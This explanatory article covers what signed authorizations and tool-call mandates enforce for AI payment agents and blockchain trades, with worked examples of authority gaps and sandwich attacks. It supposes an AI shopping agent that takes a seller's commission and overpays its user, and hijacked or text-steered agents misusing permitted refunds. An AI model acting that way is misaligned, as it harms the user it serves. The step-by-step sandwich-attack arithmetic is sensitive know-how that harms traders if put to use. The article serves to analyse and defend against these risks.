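# What an executor can extract when every action needs the user's signature

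## What a signed authorization fixes and what it leaves open

A signed authorization is a message, signed with a user's cryptographic key, that a program or service checks before allowing an action. People sign these messages to move digital money, trade on blockchains and, increasingly, let AI agents shop and pay for them. The signature can stop the executor, whoever carries out the action, from going outside the message's terms, but it usually leaves the executor some choices within those terms that can be worth money.

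Suppose a user authorizes an AI agent to buy a particular laptop for at most $1,200. An honest search would find it for $1,000, but the agent buys it for $1,150 from a seller who pays the agent $60 for the sale. The purchase passes every check because it is the right laptop and the price is under the cap. The user has overpaid by $150, and $60 of that went to the agent.

The agent here is the executor, which is whoever carries out an action the user has authorized. In other settings the executor is a firm that assembles blocks of transactions, a trading firm that fills orders, or a payment facilitator, which submits a signed payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. The mandate is all the terms the user agreed to, whether or not the signature enforces them. If the user also asked for a new machine, not a refurbished one, and the signed message contains only a payee and a price, that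 condition is part of the mandate but the signature doesn't enforce it. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority gap" for the outcomes that a signature permits but the mandate forbids. Residual discretion is what the executor can still choose once every check has passed, which in this case was the seller.

In 1997 the economists Aghion and Tirole drew a related distinction between formal and real authority. According to the summary in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. The user holds the key and so has formal authority over the purchase, but the agent ran the search and knows what was on offer.

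### A model of permitted outcomes

Let P be the set of permitted outcomes, those that pass all the checks. For each outcome x in P, let u(x) be its value to the user and g(x) the executor's gain, both in dollars. The gain includes anything that goes to the executor's associates, such as the company that runs the agent. Let h be honest execution, the outcome an executor would reach by using the same authorization for the user's benefit, with the effort the job reasonably requires.

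The user's loss is u(h) − u(x). Extraction is the part of that loss that goes to the executor or its associates, so it cannot exceed the loss or the executor's extra gain, g(x) − g(h). For the laptop, the loss is $150 and the extra gain is $60, all of which comes from the user's payment, so extraction is $60. The seller keeps the other $90 as profit or uses it to cover higher costs. If the company behind the agent also owned the seller, the seller's extra profit would count as extraction too.

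All of this can happen without the software having secret aims, because a commission paid to the operator is enough to make g(x) positive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expects that to change once agents act for many different parties.

The model is a simple form of what economists call delegated choice. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, trace it to Bengt Holmström's work of 1978. A principal who cannot tie payment to results names a set of acceptable actions, and an agent who alone sees the circumstances picks one. In *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025), the agent picks the action with the highest sum of the principal's value and the agent's own bias towards it. Such an agent would not have bought the $1,150 laptop, since its $60 gain is smaller than the user's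 $150 loss. More generally, if an agent counts each of the user's dollars as w of its own, it takes the more expensive offer when 60 is greater than 150w, that is, when w is below 0.4. With the same permission and commission, whether extraction occurs therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives the user's money.

A smaller P, with a cap of $1,000, would have prevented the loss, but if the best price that day had been $1,020, the user would have had no laptop. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, treat this trade-off as the central problem of delegation. Too narrow a set rules out choices that would have helped the principal, and too wide a set lets a biased agent choose against the principal's interest.

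Other things can go wrong with the purchase that are not extraction.

| What the agent does | User's loss | Agent's gain | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays $1,150 to a seller who gives the agent $60 | $150 | $60 | Extraction of $60 |
| Pays $1,150 because it missed the cheaper listing | $150 | $0 | Honest error |
| Pays $1,000, plus $150 for a courier the user has no use for | $150 | $0 | Waste |
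| Tries to pay $1,250 | $250 if the payment goes through | Any | Breach of the authorization |

A working check stops the breach but cannot distinguish the other three from one another, since each costs $1,150 in total. The user could not tell from a receipt for $1,150 whether the agent had been bribed or careless; somebody would have to trace the $60. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal condition for faithful execution of a user's goal, which requires the final state to satisfy every constraint the user set. The $1,150 purchase meets that condition just as well as the $1,000 purchase.

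### Signatures, blockchains and exchange pools

The US federal *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) describes how signing works. Each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. The signer's software uses a hash function to condense the message into a short string, called a digest, and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient computes a digest of the received message and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If someone changed $1,200 to $1,300 in transit, the digests differ and the check fails. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed this message and that nobody has altered it since.

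A signature protects only what the signed message contains. On a blockchain, the signature is often checked by a smart contract, a program that the network runs. The contract for USDC, a digital dollar, accepts payment authorizations with six fields, which You et al. list as payer, recipient, amount, earliest time, latest time, and a one-time number that prevents the same signature from being used twice. No field covers the quality of the goods or the price at another shop.

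A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. A transaction is a signed instruction to change it, by paying someone or by calling a smart contract, and the network executes transactions one after another in batches called blocks. *SoK* (Stouka, McMenamin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of early guarantees for transactions, distinguishes inclusion, which puts a transaction in a block, from execution, which computes its result. On Ethereum, transactions often wait in a public queue, the mempool, where anyone can read them. Each 12-second slot has one proposer with the right to add a block. *SoK* reports that more than 90% of Ethereum's blocks come through an auction called MEV-Boost, in which specialist builders bid to have proposers use their blocks. The user's signature fixes the instruction, but a builder the user has never dealt with usually decides which transactions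 run just before and after it.

For a plain payment, the position on the list rarely matters. For a trade it can matter a great deal, because of how automated exchanges set prices. An exchange pool, usually called an automated market maker, is a smart contract that holds two assets and sells either for the other at a price it computes from its holdings. In the simplest common design, the product of the two holdings stays constant. If such a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000 and charges no fees, a buyer who pays in $10,000 brings the dollar side to $1,010,000. The token side must then fall to about 990.10, so the buyer receives 9.90 tokens at an average price of $1,010. A second buyer who pays the same $10,000 receives only 9.71 tokens, at an average price of $1,030.20, which is 2% more than the first buyer paid.

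Traders guard against this with a limit price, the worst price at which their order may execute, which is like the $1,200 cap on the laptop. They often set it through a slippage tolerance, the percentage by which the executed price may be worse than the quoted one. With a quote of $1,010 and a tolerance of 1%, the limit is $1,020.10, and the second trade in the example fails. With a tolerance of 3%, the limit is $1,040.30, and the trade goes through. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, recommends strict limits for AI agents that trade because they cap the worst loss, though they do not prevent every form of extraction.

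Some users sign a result instead of a transaction. This kind of order, called an intent, states what the user wants and its limits, and leaves the method to competing parties called solvers. *Intents*, a documentation page from the Ethereum trading service CoW Protocol, explains that a trade placed directly on the blockchain has a fixed execution path, while an intent lets solvers trade on the user's behalf within the signed assets and amounts. CoW Protocol gathers signed intents into a batch, solvers have a set time to propose ways to settle it, and the winning proposal goes onto the blockchain. The winning solver must respect the signed prices, but may fill the order from exchange pools, private dealers or its own stock.

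Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the most an actor can gain by choosing which transactions to include, insert or leave out, and in what order. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a history of the subject, write it as

MEV(s, A) = max over σ in Σ(A) of profit(s, σ)

where s is the state of the ledger, A is the set of available actions, and Σ(A) contains every ordering of every subset of A. This has the shape of the laptop problem, with all valid blocks as the permitted outcomes and the block's producer as the executor. The formula gives potential MEV, what a perfect optimizer could take. Realized MEV, what somebody did take, is smaller because rivals compete, attempts fail and transactions cost money.

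Mancino and Sevim date the worry to August 2014, before Ethereum's public launch. That month, a trader using the name pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners, who then assembled the blocks, could place their own trades around a customer's. Daian and colleagues later named the phenomenon "miner extractable value". "Miner" became "maximal" as the idea spread to other actors, and Ethereum has since stopped using miners.

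Extraction is only what the user loses to the executor, whereas MEV is the executor's gain, whoever pays for it.

### Why the benchmark is disputed

Loss and extraction both depend on h, which did not happen, so somebody has to judge what an honest executor would have done. An honest executor might have rejected the $1,000 laptop because the shop had a poor returns policy, or missed it because finding it took an hour's search that nobody had paid for.

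Trading services face the same difficulty, even though they have better data. CoW Protocol's glossary defines three ways to measure the result of the same order. Surplus is the improvement on the user's limit price. Quote deviation is the gap between the price the user was shown and the price at settlement. The "Ethereum best bid and offer" is the best price across a list of well-known exchanges. If the agent had first quoted $1,030 for the laptop, the user would have gained $50 against the $1,200 limit but lost $120 against the quote and $150 against the best listed price. An executor could truthfully report the gain without mentioning either loss.

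Theory often uses a stricter standard. In the first-best benchmark that Hajiaghayi and Shin describe, the principal sees the value of every action in hindsight and takes the best one. Work by He and colleagues also measures loss against a principal with full information. That standard is clean for proofs but too harsh as a test of honesty, because it would count a loss against an honest agent for every missed bargain on an obscure site that no reasonable search would have found.

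People also disagree about whether gains that cost the user nothing visible count as extraction. A back-run is a trade placed right after a user's trade to profit from the price change it caused. By then the user already has their price. Ethereum's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* counts arbitrage, which often takes this form, among the good effects of MEV because it brings prices on different exchanges back into line. The page credits no such benefit to sandwich attacks, in which a trader buys before a user's purchase and sells right after it. A back-run extracts value from the user only if honest execution would have returned part of the profit to them. Xia and colleagues describe mechanisms for redistributing such profits, so a rebate is at least a possible benchmark. An extraction figure means little unless its benchmark is known, and figures with different benchmarks can't be compared.

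### How AI agents receive permission

An AI agent may need approval for each action. In the "Human Present" mode of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user sees the final checkout and explicitly approves both it and the payment. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for agents that log in to online services, gives every message the agent signs separate flags for "within the mandate" and "a human approved this specific action". The second flag must come with the human's own signature.

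Having to approve every action defeats much of the purpose of having an agent, so the alternative is a standing mandate with limits. In AP2's "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints, and the agent later assembles a purchase that fits them and approves it on the user's behalf. According to *ActWithin* (2026), which works from the protocol's November 2026 version, the user's open mandates contain the constraints and name the agent's key. The agent presents them with closed mandates that it has signed for one specific checkout. The merchant verifies the checkout authorization, and the user's credential provider verifies the payment authorization. The limits can include a cumulative budget and a maximum number of purchases. Algithami describes blockchain smart accounts that impose similar bounds in code, through spending limits, lists of allowed functions and session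 keys, which give an agent narrow authority in place of the master key.

The laptop order is a standing mandate, but it could also take the form of a constrained tool call. In a constrained tool call, an AI agent asks to use a tool, such as a payment service, mail program or database, and the request is allowed only if the tool and its arguments fit stated limits. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) specifies a proxy, still under construction, that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a signed mandate. Each grant in the mandate names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, may add a quota, and assigns one of three classes: run automatically, ask a human first, or forbid. The proxy rejects any call that fits no grant, and no language model takes part in the decision. For the laptop, a grant might specify the purchasing tool, the laptop's product code, a price of up to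 $1,200, a quota of one and automatic execution, which would allow the $1,150 call.

A call that ignores a cheaper offer would pass any price rule the system can express, except a lower cap. The conditions compare a call's own arguments with fixed values, ranges or lists, so they can't check offers that never became calls. Racioppi acknowledges that the constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*", and that in the worst case a compromised agent uses everything the mandate grants.

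The form of permission determines which of a few choices the executor keeps. A block builder sets the order in which actions take effect. An executor with a week to complete an action can choose when to do it. A solver chooses the route an order takes, and the laptop agent chose the counterparty. The quality of work is usually left open too, since an agent that checks only two shops has broken no rule. Where the user must approve every step, the agent generally decides what to submit for signature.

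## What signatures and tool-call limits actually enforce

When an AI agent pays for something, several parties may sign and check documents before any money moves, and those documents don't all contain the same terms. On a blockchain, only the last document restricts the payment, because the contract that moves the funds doesn't receive the others.

### From the mandate to the wallet's signature

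Suppose the user wants the laptop from the earlier example and will be away when the agent finds one. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves an open checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and an open payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. The user approves both on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, which must run on deterministic code with no language model.

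AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two constraints for the checkout mandate: a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight more for the payment: a price range, a total budget, a rule on repeat purchases, a range of dates, a link to the matching checkout mandate, and lists of allowed payees, payment instruments and payment services. A verifier can evaluate all of these from the purchase and a record of earlier ones. None compares the purchase with other offers, so none would have stopped the $1,150 laptop. Developers can add new constraint types if they specify how to evaluate them. But the merchant checks the checkout mandate, and a merchant has no good way of knowing, and no reason to admit, that another shop is cheaper.

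Once the agent has found an offer, the merchant signs a description of the exact checkout. The agent then signs closed mandates, which contain a hash of that description along with the payee, the amount and the payment instrument. If the merchant changes the cart afterwards, the hash no longer matches. Under the companion Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), merchants and platforms get these mandates only if both declare support for them.

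At least one limit depends on the agent's own software. A hijacked agent could try to use one open mandate to buy two laptops from two shops at the same time. AP2 forbids the agent from signing an overlapping purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment providers and networks can refuse the duplicate but don't have to.

If the user pays by card, the card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry before money moves. A payment in a stablecoin, a token whose value tracks the dollar, has no bank to make these checks. AP2 can settle such a payment through x402 (now in version 2), a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay over the web. A server answers a request with its terms, including the price, token, blockchain, recipient and time limit. The buyer's wallet signs a matching authorization, which a facilitator submits. Under x402's *Exact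 Scheme*, the facilitator can send the money only to the address the server specified.

The token contract checks the six signed fields listed earlier, and the signature also ties the message to one token on one blockchain. You et al. model a mandate as ten terms, and the signed message covers seven of them. It has no field for the order, the cart's contents, or the facilitator entitled to submit the payment. Their paper uses AP2's older names (intent, cart and payment mandates), but the step they study, from an approved purchase to a wallet signature, is the same.

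### The authority gap

The formal definition of the authority gap is a difference between two sets of histories, where a history is a sequence of blockchain transactions. For a mandate M, Auth(M) contains the histories the mandate allows. In these, either no money moves, or exactly one payment of the right amount goes from the payer to the right merchant on the right blockchain. The designated facilitator must submit that payment within the time window and before any cancellation, and the merchant must accept it for the right order only. For a signed authorization σ and a payment method K, Auth_K(σ) contains the histories an attacker could bring about. The authority gap is then

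Ex(M, σ) = Auth_K(σ) \ Auth(M)

or everything the signature makes possible, minus everything the mandate allows. You and colleagues call a signature "mandate-exact" when nothing remains.

Their attacker sees every signed authorization, controls any number of accounts and chooses the order of transactions, but cannot forge signatures. For eight of the nine classes of violation below, it also holds the facilitator's key. These assumptions are useful for determining what a contract enforces, but they don't show how often violations occur.

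To illustrate the classes, suppose a user authorizes a single $20 payment to a bookshop for order 17, to be made by noon on the blockchain Base through a particular facilitator. The last column counts how many of the 12 payment methods in the study leave each class open.

| Class | Example | Methods that leave it open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payee | The $20 goes to someone other than the bookshop | 4 |
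| Overdraw | One transfer takes $25 | 1 |
| Total | The spender takes $20, then another $20 | 1 |
| Late | The payment goes through at 12:05 | 3 |
| Redeemer | A stranger with a copy of the signature submits the payment | 3 |
| Order | The shop accepts the payment for order 18, which also costs $20 | 7 |
| Chain | Somebody uses the signature to take $20 on another blockchain | 0 |
| Residual | A month after the payment, the authorization still allows another withdrawal | 1 |
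| Revoke | The payment goes through after the user cancels it | 0 |

The zero for cancellation holds only if the cancellation reaches the blockchain before the payment does.

The unlimited allowance, one of the oldest of the 12 methods, is also the worst, leaving six classes open. It lets a named spender draw any amount from the user's account and send it to anyone. A limited allowance caps the amount, but the spender still chooses the recipient and has no deadline. A later version adds a signature with an expiry time, but this only limits when someone can create the allowance, so the spender can still draw on it after the signature expires. The x402 exact scheme leaves only two classes open, redeemer and order.

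A method can also pass all nine tests without fully enforcing a mandate. For example, a spender with a $20 allowance can take $10 twice. This breaks a mandate for one $20 payment, even though each transfer and the total stay within their limits.

The researchers derived these results from the contracts' rules, then tested them. They copied the code of several payment contracts from Base, Coinbase's faster, cheaper network on top of Ethereum, and ran it locally. For each method they drew 300 random mandates, with amounts from a millionth of a dollar to $1,000 and time windows from 30 seconds to a day. They then ran one honest payment and one attack per class. Twelve methods and nine attack classes make 108 combinations. The researchers skipped two because the format of blockchain transactions already rules out the attack, and ran 300 trials of each of the other 106, for a total of 31,800.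 The attacks succeeded in 20 combinations and failed in 86, exactly as predicted.

The figure of 31,800 overstates the evidence somewhat. All 300 trials within each combination came out the same way, so the researchers recommend reading the results as 106 checks. They also wrote both the predictions and the attacks. The failure of one scripted attack does not prove that a cleverer one would fail too, so they rely on their analysis of the contracts to show that.

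### What strangers could do with payments on Base

To see which methods people use, You and colleagues sampled 60 short windows on Base between 4 May and 16 November 2026 and collected all 26,653 x402-type USDC authorizations redeemed in them. Of these, 98.7% followed a bearer path, meaning that anyone who held the signature could have submitted the payment. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, which closes all nine classes, accounted for 0.5%.

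Among the 23,156 payments whose fields the researchers could decode, the median was about half a cent and 99% were below a dollar. Registered x402 facilitators submitted 97.8% of them, and Coinbase's facilitator handled 92.5% of those. The sample therefore consists mostly of micropayments submitted by one company, and may not show much about how people would authorize a $1,150 laptop. Even without Coinbase's submissions, 98.8% of the decoded payments were bearer payments.

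A stranger with a copy of such a signature can't steal the money, because the payee and amount are fixed, but can submit the payment before the proper facilitator does. The facilitator's attempt then fails, and the merchant may refuse to serve a customer who has paid. Li and colleagues had already demonstrated this on a test network. The attack is closer to vandalism than to extraction, because the customer loses but the stranger gains nothing from the payment itself.

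A dishonest buyer could also present one payment for two orders at the same price, so that the merchant delivers twice and is paid once. This works only against a merchant that checks the payee and amount but doesn't record which one-time number belongs to which order. According to You and colleagues, an earlier study by Ling and colleagues found that most x402 deployments check only the payee and amount. To see how often confusion could arise, You and colleagues examined payments in the first 20 seconds of each window. For 40.1% of them, another authorization had the same payer, payee and amount and an overlapping validity period.

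Finally, whoever holds an unredeemed signature can wait until just before it expires to use it. The researchers measured how much time was left before expiry when each payment went through, and the median was 296 seconds. That fits x402's default limit of five minutes and suggests that facilitators usually submit payments within a few seconds. More than an hour remained in 0.8% of cases, and more than 30 days in 0.6%, or about 140 payments. Delay is worth little on a fixed-price payment of half a cent, but it can be worth a great deal on a trade at a moving price.

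The researchers observed none of these abuses and describe the 98.7% as exposure, not harm. Their data would not have shown every case, because a blockchain does not record which order a merchant credits for an ordinary x402 payment.

### Closing the gap, and what it costs

The payer's software can solve the order problem by changing how it chooses the one-time number in the signed message. x402 clients normally pick this number at random, and the token contract checks only that nobody has used it before. If the software instead sets it to a hash of the mandate's terms, the merchant can compute the same hash from its own quote and compare the two. The hash for order 17 won't match the one for order 18, even when both cost $20. In tests by You and colleagues, this change alone cut successful order substitutions from 300 out of 300 to none, with no new contract and no increase in the network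 fee.

Stopping strangers from submitting the payment is harder. USDC has a second kind of authorization that only the recipient named in the signature can submit. A merchant with an ordinary account would then have to send the transaction and pay the fee itself, which it wanted the facilitator to do. Naming the facilitator as the recipient would send the money to the facilitator instead of the merchant. The remaining option is to name a small contract as the recipient. The contract would accept instructions only from the right facilitator and forward the payment to the merchant in the same transaction.

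MandateLock, written by You et al., is a minimal version of such a contract. It has no owner and nobody can upgrade it. When the facilitator calls it, the contract checks the caller and the time and recomputes the hash of the terms. It then collects the money from the payer and forwards exactly that amount to the merchant. It rejected all 10,800 attempts with an altered mandate. Of another 1,200 attempts with the original mandate, it accepted the 233 in which the caller and the time were also right.

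MandateLock uses 25% more gas, the unit in which Ethereum-type networks measure computation, than a payment only the recipient can submit. At mid-November 2026 prices, the extra gas cost $0.00018 per payment. That is negligible on a large purchase, but on the median payment of $0.0055 it raises the settlement cost from 13% of the amount with the plain x402 method to 16%. Coinbase's protocol costs about 50% more than MandateLock, but it can also hold funds in escrow and handle refunds.

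The other drawback of this stronger enforcement is that the user can no longer see from the approval request who will get the money. The wallet displays the recipient in the signed message, which is now the forwarding contract. When You and colleagues tried this in MetaMask, a widely used wallet, a direct payment showed the merchant's address, while a payment through MandateLock showed the contract's. Changing the order altered only the one-time number on the screen, which means nothing to a human reader.

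In principle, a wallet could fix this by receiving the full mandate with the request, recomputing the hash and displaying the merchant and order it stands for. Alternatively, the merchant could run its own receiving contract, whose address the wallet would then show. Another method in the study closes all nine classes and keeps the merchant visible, but it requires a standing allowance from the user, usually an unlimited one, which is the kind of permission that phishing attacks exploit. None of the 12 methods combined an empty gap with a visible merchant, a facilitator that pays the fee and no standing allowance.

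The proof that MandateLock leaves no gap also assumes an honest signer, the software that turns the approved mandate into the signed message. In *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) consider what happens when the signer isn't honest. Their motivating case is the October 2026 attack on the exchange Binance, which caused an estimated loss of $6.3 billion. In its preliminary account, Binance reported no evidence that the attackers had obtained private keys. An attacker who controls a service that is allowed to request signatures doesn't need the keys, because the signing system will produce genuine signatures for payments no customer asked for.

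Syed and colleagues propose having a separate authority keep a record of what the customer confirmed. Independent signers then decode each transaction and compare it with that record. European payment rules already require something similar, in that a customer's approval code must be specific to one amount and one payee and become invalid if either changes. The proposal also includes a spending budget as a fallback. When Syed and colleagues deliberately compromised the authority in a test on synthetic records, the malicious requests went through until they reached the budget. The budget limits the loss only for the period it covers, so if it renews every hour, an undetected attacker can take the full amount every hour.

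### Limits on tool calls

Constrained tool calls raise the same questions outside payments. In Mandato, the proxy system proposed by Racioppi, a mandate identifies the person or organization giving the authority and the agent receiving it. It sets a period of validity and can add conditions such as permitted hours. It also contains the grants, which do most of the work. A grant that lets a customer-service agent issue refunds might look like this:

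| Part of the grant | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Tool | The shop's refund tool |
| Conditions on arguments | Amount from $0 to $50; currency is US dollars; an order number is present |
| Oversight | Run automatically |
| Quota | $500 in total while the mandate is valid |

A condition can only compare an argument with a fixed value, list or range, require certain identifiers to start with a given string, or require an argument to be present or absent. Racioppi deliberately left out anything more powerful so that the proxy decides quickly and an auditor can explain each decision in one line per condition. As a result, no condition can express "the customer deserves this refund". If someone hijacks the agent, it can send ten $50 refunds to the hijacker's friends, each with an order number attached, and the proxy will allow all ten before the quota stops an eleventh.

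An agent may pass authority to another agent, but only in a narrower form. For instance, an action that needed human confirmation under the first mandate cannot become automatic under the second. Racioppi states that the system does not protect against secret messages hidden inside permitted calls or misuse that satisfies every condition.

A stricter approach is to approve one fully specified action instead of a range. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out EBL-Core, a list of requirements that existing authorization systems could adopt for high-risk actions. Every parameter that could affect the decision must have a single fixed value before approval. "Refund $37.20 to the card used for order 8841" qualifies, but "refund up to $50" does not. If the agent later changes the amount, the recipient or any other such parameter, the result counts as a new action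 and needs a new decision.

The path from proposal to action has several steps:

1. Someone with authority establishes a structured statement of what the user wants and which details the agent may fill in.
2. The agent fills them in and proposes one concrete action.
3. A deterministic check compares the action with that statement and two layers of policy. The lower layer can add restrictions but cannot relax the upper one.
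4. The check also looks at the required evidence, such as a manager's approval. Missing, expired, conflicting or unknown evidence counts as a refusal.
5. If everything passes, the system may issue a grant that works once, for that action only, and checks the conditions again when the agent uses it.

Wu and colleagues built a small version for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. This shows that the single-use rule can work in a program held in one computer's memory. The researchers state that it does not establish security in a real deployment.

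Fixing every parameter prevents changes between approval and execution, which are a danger when an agent reads untrusted text along the way. It does much less to ensure that the agent chooses good parameters. The agent still picked $37.20 and order 8841 from whatever the user's statement allowed, and the check only verifies that this choice was permitted, not that it was the best one available. A human who reviews the final action might catch a bad choice, but EBL-Core does not require human review at that point.

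Wu and colleagues also list problems their requirements cannot rule out. The structured statement may misrepresent what the human wanted. The evidence may be false even when the system classifies it as valid. The same action may be possible through another route that bypasses the check, and the tool may not do what the approved action describes. They treat all of these as the responsibility of whoever deploys the system.

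Other controls for AI agents work similarly. Progent (Shi et al., 2025) compares the tool name and arguments of every call with symbolic rules. According to Wu et al., it can narrow an agent's privileges automatically but needs separate approval to widen them. You et al. point out that Progent and CaMeL, another defence from 2025, constrain what an agent decides or which tools it may call, but not what a signed payment permits once it has left the agent. An operator who also wants to limit what signed payments permit therefore needs a separate check.

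Protecting the agent's credentials does not remove the problem either. *Agent Authenticator* proposes login keys that each work for only one service, so malicious text cannot make the agent log in to a site for which it has no key. The text can still make the agent misuse the services its mandate permits.

### What an exact signature still permits

Closing the authority gap makes the signature enforce the mandate, but the mandate may still allow many outcomes. Even in the model of You and colleagues, where the payee and amount are fixed, Auth(M) includes payment at any moment in the time window and no payment at all. A facilitator that stalls or refuses to submit the transaction therefore stays within Auth(M). The model doesn't cover mandates that allow any amount up to a cap, which are the usual kind when a user sends an agent shopping.

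For those mandates, the agent has most of its freedom before the final signature. Suppose the laptop mandate names three shops and a cap of $1,200, and the shops charge $1,000, $1,080 and $1,150. All three offers satisfy it. If the agent picks the $1,150 offer, it closes the mandate for that checkout, and a contract like MandateLock then ensures that exactly $1,150 goes to that shop for that order, once. The user overpays by $150 even though the authority gap is empty.

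AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent malicious text from steering an agent. It concedes that an agent may make poor purchases but promises that the constraints will limit the damage. For this order, the limit is $200, the difference between the cap and the best offer. The agent can overspend by that full amount even when the signature matches its mandate exactly.

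## Trading ahead of and behind a user's order

A signed trade usually doesn't specify which other trades run just before and after it. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), which gave MEV its name, showed that bots on Ethereum were already competing to profit from this. The paper could measure only a narrow set of arbitrage trades, which had earned more than $6 million according to Mancino and Sevim.

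Later work made the idea precise. In *Unity is Strength* (Obadia, Salles and colleagues, 2021), the value that a party P extracts with a sequence of actions σ is the change in P's balance b:

profit(s, σ) = b(s′, P) − b(s, P)

Here s is the state of the ledger before the actions and s′ is the state after them. MEV, as defined earlier, is the largest such profit over every selection and ordering of the available actions. In *A theoretical basis for MEV* (2023), those actions are all the transactions a party can build from its private knowledge and the pending transactions it sees. *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance* (2024) quotes Ethereum's definition, which excludes the standard block reward and network fees, so a block producer that collects only those has extracted no MEV.

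### A sandwich attack, step by step

Suppose an exchange pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, keeps the product of the two amounts constant and charges no fee. A user wants to spend 20,000 USDC on ETH. If no other trade executes first, the user will receive 9.901 ETH at an average price of 2,020 USDC. The user sets a slippage tolerance of 1%, so the signed order can execute only if it returns at least 9.802 ETH.

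An attacker who sees the order can buy ETH first, let the user buy at the higher price, and then sell.

| Step | ETH in pool | USDC in pool | Trader receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000.000 | 2,000,000 | |
| Attacker spends 10,126 USDC | 994.963 | 2,010,126 | 5.037 ETH |
| User spends 20,000 USDC | 985.161 | 2,030,126 | 9.802 ETH |
| Attacker sells 5.037 ETH | 990.198 | 2,019,798 | 10,328 USDC |

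The attacker makes 202 USDC, and the user receives exactly the signed minimum. Every check passes.

To find the right size for the first purchase, the attacker works backwards from the user's minimum. If the pool holds y USDC when the user's order arrives, the user receives

2,000,000,000 × 20,000 / (y × (y + 20,000)) ETH

where the first number is the pool's constant product. Setting this equal to 9.802 gives y = 2,010,126, so the attacker must add 10,126 USDC. A smaller purchase would leave some of the user's tolerance unused. A larger one would make the user's order fail, and the attacker would have nobody to profit from.

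The profit is quicker to calculate from the pool's net change. The attacker ends up with no ETH, so the pool has lost only the user's 9.802 ETH. Buying that amount from the undisturbed pool would have cost 19,798 USDC. The user paid 20,000, and the attacker kept the 202 USDC difference. Buying the missing 0.099 ETH from the pool now would also cost the user 202 USDC, so the attacker's gain equals the user's loss.

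The same reasoning gives a general formula for this kind of pool:

profit = t × D × x / (x − m)

where t is the tolerance, D the amount the user spends, x the pool's initial ETH and m the user's minimum. In the example the last factor is 1.0099. For any order that is small relative to the pool it is close to 1, so the profit is roughly the tolerance times the order size. At a tolerance of 3%, the attacker could make 606 USDC from the same order by spending about 30,800 USDC first. The tolerance therefore works as a budget for extraction, much like the gap between the best laptop price and the $1,200 cap. The laptop agent, though, had to find a more expensive seller, whereas the sandwich attacker creates the bad price itself.

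Fees reduce the attacker's profit. If the pool charged 0.3% per trade, the attacker would pay about 60 USDC on its two trades. Orders below roughly 6,000 USDC in this pool would then not be worth attacking at any tolerance, because the fees would exceed the gain. Splitting large trades into small ones does not reliably protect users. *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (Ferreira and Parkes, 2023) explains that an attacker can line up many small purchases from different users and trade before and after the whole group as if it were one large order.

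### Why users leave a tolerance

Ferreira and Parkes also prove a general version of the example. A user orders q tokens and will pay at most p for each. Let Y be what q tokens would cost in the undisturbed pool. Someone who can choose the order of transactions freely, and faces no fees, can make the user pay the full q × p and keep

q × p − Y

This holds for every pool whose price rises without bound as buyers drain it. In the example, q × p is 20,000 USDC and Y is 19,798. If a user orders a fixed number of tokens without a limit price, their loss has no upper bound.

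A user who spends a fixed sum can't lose more than that sum, but without a minimum they can lose most of it. If the order for 20,000 USDC had no minimum, an attacker with 2,000,000 USDC could leave the user with 2.49 ETH and make about 15,000 USDC. In March 2025, a trader on Ethereum exchanged 220,000 USDC for another dollar token and received only about 5,000. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to a sandwich attack. Any minimum the trader signed can't have been higher than the amount received.

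Setting the tolerance to zero would remove the attacker's profit, but the order would also fail whenever another user happened to buy first. If someone spends 20,000 USDC in the example pool just before our user, our user can get only 9.707 ETH, about 2% less than expected, so the order would fail even with a 1% tolerance. The user still pays the network fee for a failed transaction, because otherwise anyone could flood the network with useless transactions for free. The user then has to try again at a price that may have moved further.

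Users must choose between a tight price limit, which makes trades fail often, and a loose one, which lets attackers take more. The right balance depends on how busy the market is. A limit of a fraction of a percent may be enough for a quiet pool, but it rarely is for a new token whose price jumps every few seconds. Ferreira and Parkes mainly propose restricting how a block producer may order trades, so that users don't have to rely on tight limits.

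### Trades that follow the user's order

Some trades around a user's order don't worsen the user's price. Suppose the user buys 9.901 ETH for 20,000 USDC without being attacked, which raises the pool's price from 2,000 to about 2,040 USDC per ETH. If ETH still costs 2,000 USDC elsewhere, a back-runner can buy 9.901 ETH there for 19,802 USDC and sell it to the pool for 20,000. The back-runner makes 198 USDC, almost as much as in the sandwich, but the user still receives all 9.901 ETH.

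The back-run benefits the next buyer, who would pay an average of 2,020 USDC per ETH to spend another 20,000 USDC in this pool, instead of 2,060 without the back-run. Some MEV is useful because it corrects prices in this way.

A trade placed ahead of the user's order can also be harmless to the user. Some traders add their own funds to a pool just before a large order, collect a share of its trading fee, and withdraw straight afterwards. The deeper pool generally gives the user a better price, but the pool's regular depositors earn less of the fee.

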